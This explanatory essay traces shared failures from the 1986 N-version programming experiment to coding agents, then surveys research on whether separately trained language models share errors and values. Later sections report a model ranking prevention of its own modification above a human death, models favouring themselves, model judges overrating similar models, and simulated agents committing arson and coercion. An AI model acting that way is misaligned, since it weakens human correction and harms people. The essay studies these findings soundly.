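Companies ran separately written programs together in critical systems before anyone had rigorously tested whether such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two early cases. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. On the railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Some engineers also wanted to use agreement as a test of correctness, by running two versions on a huge number of inputs and checking by hand only where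 the results differed. One suggested that a vote among versions would make mail-order software from hobbyists reliable enough. All these uses depend on the versions not making the same mistake, because comparing them can't reveal an error they all share.

### Twenty-seven programs in Pascal

Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine. Each student wrote a program to read simulated radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The decision depended on 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Each program also had to output its intermediate results, so every test produced 241 yes-or-no values.

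The students worked separately, all in Pascal, and had 15 worked examples for debugging. A program counted as finished once it passed 200 random tests. All 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. To find out whether the failures were independent, Knight and Leveson started from each program's own failure rate pᵢ. If the failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on an input is

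P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

A similar formula gives P₁, the probability that exactly one program fails, so the probability that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates that two or more should have failed together on 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

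Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs, so the overlap can't be explained only by habits that students at one university might share from a teacher. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of shared inputs would have been 0.3.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but near zero the cosine hardly changes. The cosines of 0.1° and 0.2° are both 1.0000 to four decimal places, so a comparison of limited precision treats the angles as equal. Other students, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle at one of the points can be 0° but forgot that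 it can also be 180°.

Some of the faults found in only one program were simple slips, such as typing the wrong index for a list of numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch most of these slips but miss the misconceptions that many people share. They didn't blame the specification, which engineers had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

The study covered one problem, and its programs had only 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the students had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer among them wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the result, and in 1990 the pair published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accuses the critics of misdescribing the experiment. The original paper warned that calculations that assume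 programs fail independently make a system look more reliable than it is, but it didn't reject N-version programming.

### Why independent teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that independent work doesn't guarantee independent failures. They imagine a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of them whose program would fail on it, so θ measures how difficult the input is. If two programmers are picked at random and never communicate, the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

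P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the failure rate of a typical program. Its square is the rate at which two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. It can't be negative, so programs written by separate teams fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and the two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

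Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult enough that half of all programs fail on each one, and no program fails on the rest. A typical program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.005² = 0.0025% of inputs. They actually both fail on 1% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%, a hundred times as many, because any input that one program fails on must be difficult, and a second program has a 50% chance of failing on it too.

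A three-way vote fails on an input with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. For θ = 0.1 this is 2.8%, compared with 10% for one program. For θ = 0.5 it is 50%, the same as for one program, so in the example above three programs with a vote would still fail on 0.5% of inputs. Where more than half of programmers go wrong, voting makes failure more likely. At θ = 0.6 the vote fails 65% of the time, and adding more versions brings this closer to 100%.

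Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they tried plausible values. In one case, a typical program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures had been independent, five versions would have been enough to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but because some inputs were harder than others, it took 17. In another case, seven versions worked best, and adding more made the system worse.

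### When different methods help

The calculation changes if the teams work in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, give each method its own difficulty function. The idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, is that what is difficult with one language or technique may be easy with another. For methods A and B, the probability of a joint failure becomes

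P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are difficult for both methods and negative if inputs that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. If the covariance is negative, two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example where 1% of inputs are difficult, the versions never fail together if each method has its own difficult 1% and the two sets don't overlap. If half of the difficult inputs are the same for both, the versions fail together on 0.125% of inputs, which is 50 times the independent prediction. To match that prediction, the two sets could share only one difficult input in a hundred. A method that removes some of the shared difficulties is useful, but it has to remove nearly all of them before joint failures become as rare as independence predicts.

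Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision*, looked for such an effect in thousands of small programs from a website where anyone can submit solutions to programming problems. They used each programmer's first attempt at three problems, written in C, C++ or Pascal. One problem, which more than 13,000 programmers attempted, involves sequences made by starting from a whole number and repeatedly halving it if it is even, or multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 if it is odd. The program has to find the longest such sequence for starting numbers within a given range.

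The study measured how much less often a pair of programs failed than a single program, counting a pair as failing only when both programs did. Among programs that failed on more than about 3% of inputs, the failures were almost independent. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory if many poor programs fail on almost everything, since those programs make every input about equally difficult. For programs that failed on less than 1% of inputs, the improvement levelled off at a factor of 10 to 100. If two programs each failed on 0.1% of inputs and their failures were independent, the pair would fail 1,000 times less often than either program alone.

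Pairs with one program in Pascal and one in C or C++ did as well as other pairs or better, whereas pairs with one in C and one in C++, a closely related language, did less well. This is partly because programmers made fewer mistakes with one common kind of loop in Pascal. However, van der Meulen and Revilla considered the evidence too weak for a definite conclusion. The largest gain came from a set that had few Pascal programs left after they removed the least reliable programs to imitate testing.

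### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

Having a program written dozens of times used to be expensive, but coding agents have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat the 1986 experiment. They took five agent systems, which ran 23 models between them, and asked each pairing of system and model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. The agents received the original specification, 15 worked examples and a function for comparing numbers, but no suggested method.

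Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and went on to the million random inputs. Of the others, 12 didn't deliver the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer. Eighteen of the passing programs were written in Python, 17 in Rust and 13 in Pascal.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
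| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |

The excess looks smaller than in 1986, at 3.7 times the prediction instead of about ten. However, the worst program failed so often that chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115 expected cases. The excess is much larger within a single language. The 13 Pascal programs were expected to fail together on about 3 inputs but did so on 419. The count was also 419 for Python and for Rust, against predictions of 24 and 5. Shape of Code's recalculation gives counts between 424 and 426 and shows the same overall pattern.

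Ron and colleagues then compared 761 pairs of programs written in different languages. In 615 of them, at least one program never failed, so there were no shared failures to look for. In 81 of the remaining 146 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 40 pairs, the failures overlapped no more than chance would suggest, and in the other 25 they overlapped more than that but not completely.

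In the published counts, 40 of the 64 pairs written in the same language (63%) failed on identical inputs, compared with 55% of pairs in different languages. Using different agent systems made a similarly small difference: 55% of those pairs failed on identical inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system. Both comparisons count each of the same 21 failing programs in many pairs, so gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

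So many identical pairs are possible only if one large group of programs failed in exactly the same way. The counts are consistent with a group of 16 programs, eight in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal, that all failed on the same 419 inputs.

### The wrong circle

The cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program has to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three.

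If all three angles of a triangle are acute, the smallest circle that contains it is its circumcircle, the circle through all three corners. For a flat triangle, the circumcircle can be much larger. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred midway between the first two, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle gives the wrong answer.

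Two other conditions, which involve an angle at a point, were ambiguous. A program can compare the inside angle with a limit just below 180° or the outside angle with a limit just above it. The two tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the comparison function treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than a small fraction of their size. The outside angle is larger, so its tolerance is also larger, and the two tests gave different answers when the angle was very close to the limit.

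Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle errors better than the circle errors, since the specification called for checking whether the points fit in a circle and the agents' programs checked something else. As Ron and colleagues point out, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, had also found that a small number of fault types caused most of the shared failures in the students' programs.

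It is unclear how much of the agents' agreement on a wrong method comes from the problem and how much from their training. All the models learned from overlapping text, and the specification has been public for decades. Each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program, so the study can't show whether a model would repeat its mistake.

### What the vote achieved

Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of every possible group of three programs, 17,296 groups from the 48 programs, on each of the million inputs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. No group failed more than 419 times, whereas the worst single program failed 10,469 times. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful even though the failures are not independent.

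Most of the improvement comes from outvoting the single worst program, whose failures alone add 10,469 / 48 ≈ 218 to the average for single programs. More testing would have achieved the same, because a program that fails on 1.05% of inputs passes 200 random tests about 12% of the time but would almost never pass 1,000.

The vote was much less effective against the wrong circle. If at least two programs in a group of three are among the 16 with identical failures, the majority is wrong on all 419 inputs. About a quarter of the groups (4,400) have this problem, and they account for roughly 107 of the 131 failures that remain on average. If the programs had failed at the same rates but independently, a group of three would have failed about 0.3 times in a million.

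An older paper, *Modelling software design diversity* by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, came to a similar view. It reports clear evidence that separately written versions increase reliability somewhat, but no agreement about how much. The reliability of any particular system built this way is also hard to establish.

These studies count two programs as failing together even if they give different wrong answers. A system that only has to detect errors, like the railway signals in Gothenburg, would still detect these failures because the answers differ. It would miss the wrong circle, because the programs that share that mistake give the same wrong answer.

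### What a language can change

Most programming languages can express the same calculations, but they use different defaults for details the programmer doesn't specify. The table gives some examples.

| Detail | Calculation | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow | 2,147,483,647 + 1 | 2,147,483,648 in Python, −2,147,483,648 with Java's standard integers |
| Default precision | Does 0.1 + 0.2 equal 0.3? | No in Python, which uses 64 bits; yes in Fortran, which normally uses 32 |
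| Whole-number division | −7 divided by 2 | −4 in Python, −3 in Java |
| Evaluation order | Read a number, read the next one and subtract, with 5 and 3 waiting | 2 in Java; 2 or −2 in C, depending on the compiler |
| Library routine | Round 2.5 to a whole number | 2 in Python, 3 in Rust |

Java's standard integers have 32 bits, and a result that is too large wraps round to the negative end of the range, whereas Python's integers grow to hold it. Programs in the two languages can therefore disagree on the halving and tripling problem. From a start of 113,383, the sequence peaks at 2,482,111,348, which is too large for a signed 32-bit integer. A Java program with standard integers continues from −1,812,855,948 instead, while a direct translation into Python gives the right answer.

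A language can also prevent a fault. One student in 1986 forgot to set a function's return value in one branch, so the function returned whatever was in memory. None of the Pascal compilers in the experiment checked for this, and the program failed 607 times. Rust's compiler rejects such a function.

These differences affect particular kinds of input, such as very large numbers or exact ties, and a precise specification can remove most of them. They can also make correct programs disagree. In an experiment before Knight and Leveson's, programs appeared to have failed because they added numbers in different orders and got slightly different results. Rounding makes identical neural networks disagree in much the same way. To avoid this problem, Knight and Leveson gave all the students the same function for comparing numbers.

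Programming languages offer less protection against a mistaken idea, because a programmer who confuses two circles will do so in Pascal, Python or Rust. Shape of Code says that mistakes and assumptions generally tend not to depend on the language, and reports no clear difference between the three languages in the agents' results. The Rust programs failed only on the two circle conditions, while some Pascal and Python programs also had other faults. But with 13 to 18 programs in each language, this difference may be chance.

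### Chess engines in 17 languages

The interceptor program has one correct output for each input. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) studied a task that leaves much more freedom. They had two coding agents write 34 chess engines, programs that choose moves, in 17 languages. These included C, Rust, COBOL (an old business language), LaTeX (a typesetting system) and Brainfuck (a deliberately awkward language with only eight commands). The instructions contained no chess knowledge. The agents produced at least one working engine in every language.

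Two chess engines can agree on every legal move and still choose different ones, because the rules determine which moves are legal but engines may rate positions differently. A standard test of the legal moves counts every possible sequence up to a certain length. From the starting position there are 20 sequences of one move and 400 of two, whatever language the engine is written in. To choose a move, an engine looks ahead and rates the positions it could reach with an evaluation function. The simplest such function adds up the values of the pieces, but others also give credit for a safe king or a sound arrangement of pawns.

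The agents followed the same general plan in every language, but which features they included and how they wrote them varied widely from one family of languages to another. Only engines in mainstream compiled languages, which a compiler translates into fast machine code, reached Elo ratings of 1900 to 2100. Engines in specialised or exotic languages were hundreds to thousands of points weaker. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger side can expect to win about ten games out of eleven.

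The languages may not have caused these differences. Acher and Jézéquel list six other factors that they couldn't separate from language, including the models' proficiency in each language, the effort put into each engine and chance variation between sessions. Two sessions in the same language could produce substantially different engines.

The study also shows that versions in different languages can be less separate than they appear. A chess engine that was supposed to be written entirely in CSS, a language for laying out web pages, at first used an existing Python library to play the chess. If several versions call the same library, any fault in it affects them all, and a vote among them can't correct it.

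### From program faults to beliefs and values

A difference between two programs survives restarts because it is part of the code. A program with the wrong circle behaves like someone with a false belief about geometry, giving the same wrong answer whenever the same kind of triangle comes up. The comparison is loose, since the program doesn't assign probabilities and the mistake affects only two conditions.

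Eckhardt and Lee's theory applies more broadly than the experiments because it doesn't depend on how the systems were built. It can describe a population of training runs instead of programmers, with θ(x) as the share of trained models that get question x wrong. If some questions are harder than others, models that companies train in complete isolation will still share more errors than they would if their errors were independent. The size of this excess has to be measured directly on such models, because the figures from the interceptor program describe only one small geometry problem.

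The theory is harder to apply to values because it needs a standard for what counts as a failure. Both interceptor experiments had a specification that determined all 241 outputs and a reference program to check them against. If a developer asks two teams for an assistant that is helpful but cautious, the teams may build systems with different priorities without either making a mistake. The chess engines are closer to this case because their evaluation functions express preferences that the instructions left open, but they still shared the aim of winning and had a rating that measured success. Systems with a vaguer goal could plausibly differ more. A vote among them would show which priority is most common, but not which one the developer intended.

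Programming language probably matters little for the values of a neural network, because its learned behaviour is in the weights. Rewriting the surrounding software in another language mainly changes the rounding, unless the new version contains a bug. The language can matter more for a program like the hospital planner, which carries out the plan with the highest score. Suppose one plan has a total benefit of 2.5 billion and every other plan scores a few thousand. A Python version would choose the first plan. In a Java version with standard integers, that plan's total would wrap round to about −1.8 billion, so it would come last. The two programs would disagree only when a plan was extraordinarily good.

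## Do separately trained models share beliefs and values?

Companies that train competing language models may share less than teams that separately write the same program from one specification. The companies choose their own designs and random seeds, and their models' weights have no common ancestor unless one company builds on another's release. Their common origin consists mostly of overlapping public text, similar training methods and the world that the text describes. The models still make many of the same mistakes, and they give broadly similar answers when researchers ask what they prefer. Shared text, shared methods and a shared world could each produce some of this similarity, so the cause is hard to determine.

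### The same wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so agreement on wrong answers is better evidence that the models are alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face's leaderboard (349 models and 12,032 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

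When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would produce a match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Random picking is a weak standard of comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that, of the models that miss a question, 75% choose one wrong option and 12.5% choose each of the other two. Two models that err independently then match with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² ≈ 0.59, almost the HELM figure. Students in the interceptor experiment confused angles with their cosines without copying from each other, and models could also make the same mistake independently. Errors in the answer key would raise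 the figure too, because models that give the true answer would all count as making the same mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how the match rate depends on the pair. On HELM, it was about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies. It rose to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate, but a shared maker added only 2 percentage points. On the other leaderboard, the same gain in accuracy added 5 points, a shared maker added 7 and a shared basic design added 8. Some models from different companies may be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

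Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA, which adapts the idea behind Cohen's kappa to the probabilities that models give to each option. If every question has n options, it is

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C), with C = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) / (n − 1).

A is the chance that the two models agree if each draws its answer at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. C is the agreement expected of two unrelated models, where q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities they give to the right answer. With q₁ = q₂ = 0.7 and four options, C is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, so if A is 0.64, κ = (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25. Using probabilities prevents near-ties from counting as full disagreements. A model that splits its probability 49 to 51 between two options has almost the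 same belief as one that splits it 51 to 49.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. However, a positive κ doesn't by itself prove a common cause, because the formula for C treats all questions as equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts excess joint errors whenever some questions are harder than others.

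Shared mistakes make one model a less reliable marker of another's work, because the marker accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right on 71% of questions and a large Llama model on 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

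Kim and colleagues simulated a different consequence using 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose independently, only 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of this agreement may be legitimate, since employers with good judgement would also turn down many of the same people.

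### When no answer is correct

A shared world can explain why models agree on facts, but not why they would choose the same metaphor. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used the embeddings to score how similar pairs of answers were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases when writing an advertisement for iPhone cases.

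The similarity scores look less striking next to a better baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study compared these scores only with scores for answers to unrelated requests. As a baseline, they measured the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

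| Pair of answers | Typical similarity |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Same request, different models | 0.71 to 0.82 |

The least similar models in the original study therefore score barely higher than two different ideas would. Some similarity remains, since 61% of pairs in one of the original tests scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind exists, partly because nobody has collected human answers for comparison. In their sample of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers about time mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

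In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for single words and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. Each of 105 models received 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% of those for tools. When models were asked just to pick a word, 46% of answers were "serendipity". For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with those from older studies in which people listed examples. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20.

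*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares which passages people and models judge important in 120 web documents. The people had highlighted passages for their own purposes, and 18 models from 11 companies marked passages in the same documents. Agreement between two readers was 0.040 on the study's scale, while the median for two models was 0.093. That median rose from 0.056 for two models from 2024 to 0.178 for two from 2026. Newer models also agreed more with readers, but no more than readers agreed with one another.

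### Likeness inside the networks

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) observed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision and language models get larger, their internal states represent the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

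In a common test, researchers feed the same 1,024 snippets of text to two models. For each snippet, they find the ten others that produce the most similar internal states in each model, then count how many of these nearest neighbours the models have in common. Unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours (10 in 1,023).

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) questioned whether rising scores show convergence. Larger models can score higher by chance, for instance because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and larger models have more layers to pair. Gröger's group estimated this effect by shuffling the items to remove any real correspondence. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth in overall similarity largely vanished after they corrected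 for the effect. Larger models still agreed more on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best match among layers can itself remove the trend, so whether the overall geometry converges remains an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on more philosophical grounds that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations rather than a common grasp of reality.

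Similar internal states also don't guarantee similar abilities. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compared three families of models with different designs but the same training text. Larger models had more similar internal states across families, yet their ability to retrieve a fact from earlier in a long text still depended on the design. Beliefs and values could differ in the same way. Two models may both place "vaccine" near "immunity" and still give different probabilities to a claim about a new vaccine. They may group outcomes the same way but prefer different ones.

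### Inferring values from forced choices

The main evidence that models have similar values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeated each question and presented the outcomes in both orders because answers varied. They then used the choices to estimate each outcome's utility, a number for how much the model prefers it.

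The method assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one question to the next around an average μ, with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses x about 76% of the time. Software finds the values of μ and σ that best fit all the observed choices. If they also predict choices that the software hasn't seen, the preferences are coherent in the sense that one ranking accounts for them.

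The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models also had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports similar coherence in seven newer models, whose fitted rankings predicted 94% of unseen choices on average.

Mazeika and colleagues then compared the utilities of different models. These became more alike as the models' general ability rose, even between models from different families, and the team called this utility convergence. Most models also had similar preferences among 150 proposals for US policy. The team suspects that the models converge because their training texts overlap, but didn't test this.

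Part of the trend may come from less noise in the answers. If r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the variation in two models' measured utilities that reflect stable preferences, then

measured correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂).

If the true correlation between two models is 0.8, the measured correlation is only 0.4 when both answer inconsistently (r = 0.5), but 0.72 when both answer consistently (r = 0.9). The study used a slightly different measure of similarity, but noise affects it in much the same way. More capable models could therefore look more alike merely because they answer more consistently.

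The measured similarity also depends on which outcomes the models compare. Almost any model trained on human writing will rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt. A list with many such easy comparisons will produce a high overall similarity, even between models that disagree on the hard ones.

### Preferences that depend on the task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model keeps the same preferences across tasks. They made five models choose between options, either in a standalone question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment the models compared 15 countries, for example on which had the more interesting culture. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question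 did so in 10% and changing the sampling temperature in 5%. Across the models, about a fifth of the choices were inconsistent when the two countries swapped places.

A second experiment repeated the work on utilities with 50 outcomes. The broad ranking stayed similar between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. But the exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome is worth as much as another, were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

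This undermines precise claims such as Mazeika and colleagues' estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It does less to undermine the claim that models have similar broad rankings, since those hardly changed. Surveys of models' cultural values face a similar problem. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether such results are stable and whether a model's view on one issue predicts its views on others, and found significant limitations.

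Compared with their own averages, all five models also favoured countries of the Global South more when writing a video script and countries of the Global North more when answering the bare question. Their overall preferences still differed, with the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models favouring the South on matters of taste. A tester who asks one model for an essay and another for a script could mistake the effect of the task for a difference between the models.

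Some preferences diverge because they refer to the model itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favour themselves over rivals. In a follow-up, three of the four models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, switched to favouring a rival when the instructions gave them its identity. These models share a tendency to favour whatever they take themselves to be, which leads them to opposite choices.

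### Five societies under the same rules

Forced choices are a poor guide to what models do over days or weeks. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at Emergence AI built a simulated world, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, to measure how agents' behaviour drifts over such periods, how they govern themselves and how agents from different model families influence one another.

In May 2026 the company ran five worlds in parallel for 15 days. Each world had ten agents with professions, lasting memories and more than 120 tools, including one for arson, according to aigovernancelead's newsletter account, *Emergence World*. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini each controlled one world, and the fifth mixed several models. The agents could put up public buildings and vote on laws, according to Riethmüller's *Research simulation*.

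The worlds had very different outcomes. Angelo reports in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026) that Grok's agents committed 180 crimes and all died within four days. A brief second-hand account, Whale Alert's *Study finds continuous AI agents in Emergence World developed coordinated arson* (2026), counts 683 crimes in Gemini's world and none in Claude's. GPT-5 Mini's agents committed almost no crimes, but many died because they failed at tasks necessary for survival. In the mixed world, Claude agents reportedly began to use coercion.

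Copeland writes in *What can five chaotic virtual societies teach us about AI procurement risk?* that the model was the only variable, but chance also varied between the worlds. With only one world per model, the results can't separate a model's usual tendency from the luck of a single run. The ten agents in a society aren't independent trials, because one early theft can provoke retaliation that every agent remembers. Small accidents can then have lasting effects, as early draws do in Pólya's urn. Repeating each world ten times would show whether Grok's society usually collapses.

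The models also differed in ability. The deaths in GPT-5 Mini's world suggest poor planning more than a lack of interest in survival. If the report about the mixed world is right, Claude's record in its own world depended partly on the other agents all being Claude too. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the choice of model can matter a great deal over time, but weak evidence about which values each model has.

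### Whether a shared world can pull on values

A common argument holds that observing the same world makes models' beliefs converge but does not affect their values. The claim about beliefs follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose one model gives a pipeline leak a prior probability of 10% and another gives it 90%. Both then see the same independent readings, each with an 80% chance of being right. If "yes" readings outnumber "no" readings by six, both models multiply their odds of a leak by 4⁶ = 4,096. The first model ends at about 99.8% and the second at about 99.997%.

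The same readings give neither model a reason to change its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends a general version of this point, the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal.

The argument is sound but limited, and it describes language models poorly. Their beliefs come mainly from text, which can spread errors as well as evidence. The world alone also doesn't explain why two models give the same wrong answer, unless the question itself makes that answer seem plausible.

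Values depend more on evidence about the world than the argument suggests, because that evidence includes what people write about their values. A model has to learn what people approve of to predict human writing well, and models trained on similar text will learn much the same things. Developers then train the models to give answers that people approve of, so the models can end up with similar preferences, even though evidence about pipelines would never have produced them.

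The sign error at OpenAI shows how much a model's values depend on the last step of training. The reversed reward was based on what people liked, but it trained the model to prefer the opposite. Knowing what people value therefore doesn't give a model those values. Similar training goals seem to do more to align models' values than learning about the same world does.

Separately trained models can also agree about what is useful because they learn about the same world. Mazeika and colleagues tested models on 20 small scenarios in which some starting states were more likely than others to lead to a good result. Larger models increasingly preferred the states that led to better results, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. Two models with different final goals could both prefer having more money because it helps with either goal, so similar answers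 about money would be weak evidence that their final goals match.

### Shared text and copied answers

Companies' models usually have training text, training methods and copying in common, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributes to their similarity. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text generated by other models, but they do not determine the causes.

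The frequency of words in ordinary text explains only a little of Parikh's result. If models had chosen among the recorded answers in proportion to word frequency, the most popular answer in each category would have averaged 12% of answers. It averaged 63%. Of the 122 words that models picked when they had a free choice, "serendipity" ranked only 113th by frequency in ordinary text.

Parikh looked for the source of the common answers in three sets of open models whose developers had released copies from several stages of training. The models moved most towards those answers during supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate example replies. Later stages changed little. This suggests that the common answers come from the examples and how developers use them, though fine-tuning may only strengthen preferences that the model already had. Developers often have other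 models write some of the examples, so the result doesn't show whether the answers come from shared methods or from copying.

If copying were the main cause, one might expect newer models to be steadily more alike as models write more of the available text. The study of highlighted passages fits this, since models from 2026 agreed with each other more than three times as much as models from 2024 did. But newer models are also more capable, and Parikh found no general trend across releases after accounting for model size and tier. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conformist over time, while Claude became less so in its newest generation.

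The small PolyPythias models disagreed on many questions even though they learned from the same documents. Larger models might agree more.

Copying another model's output probably passes on its visible habits more easily than hidden ones, since subliminal learning is much weaker between models with different starting weights. A direct test would be to train several models on text from before chatbots became common, then fine-tune half of them on replies from people and the other half on replies from one existing model. If only the second half converged on "serendipity", copying would be the likely cause. If both halves did, the cause would have to be the older text or the training method.

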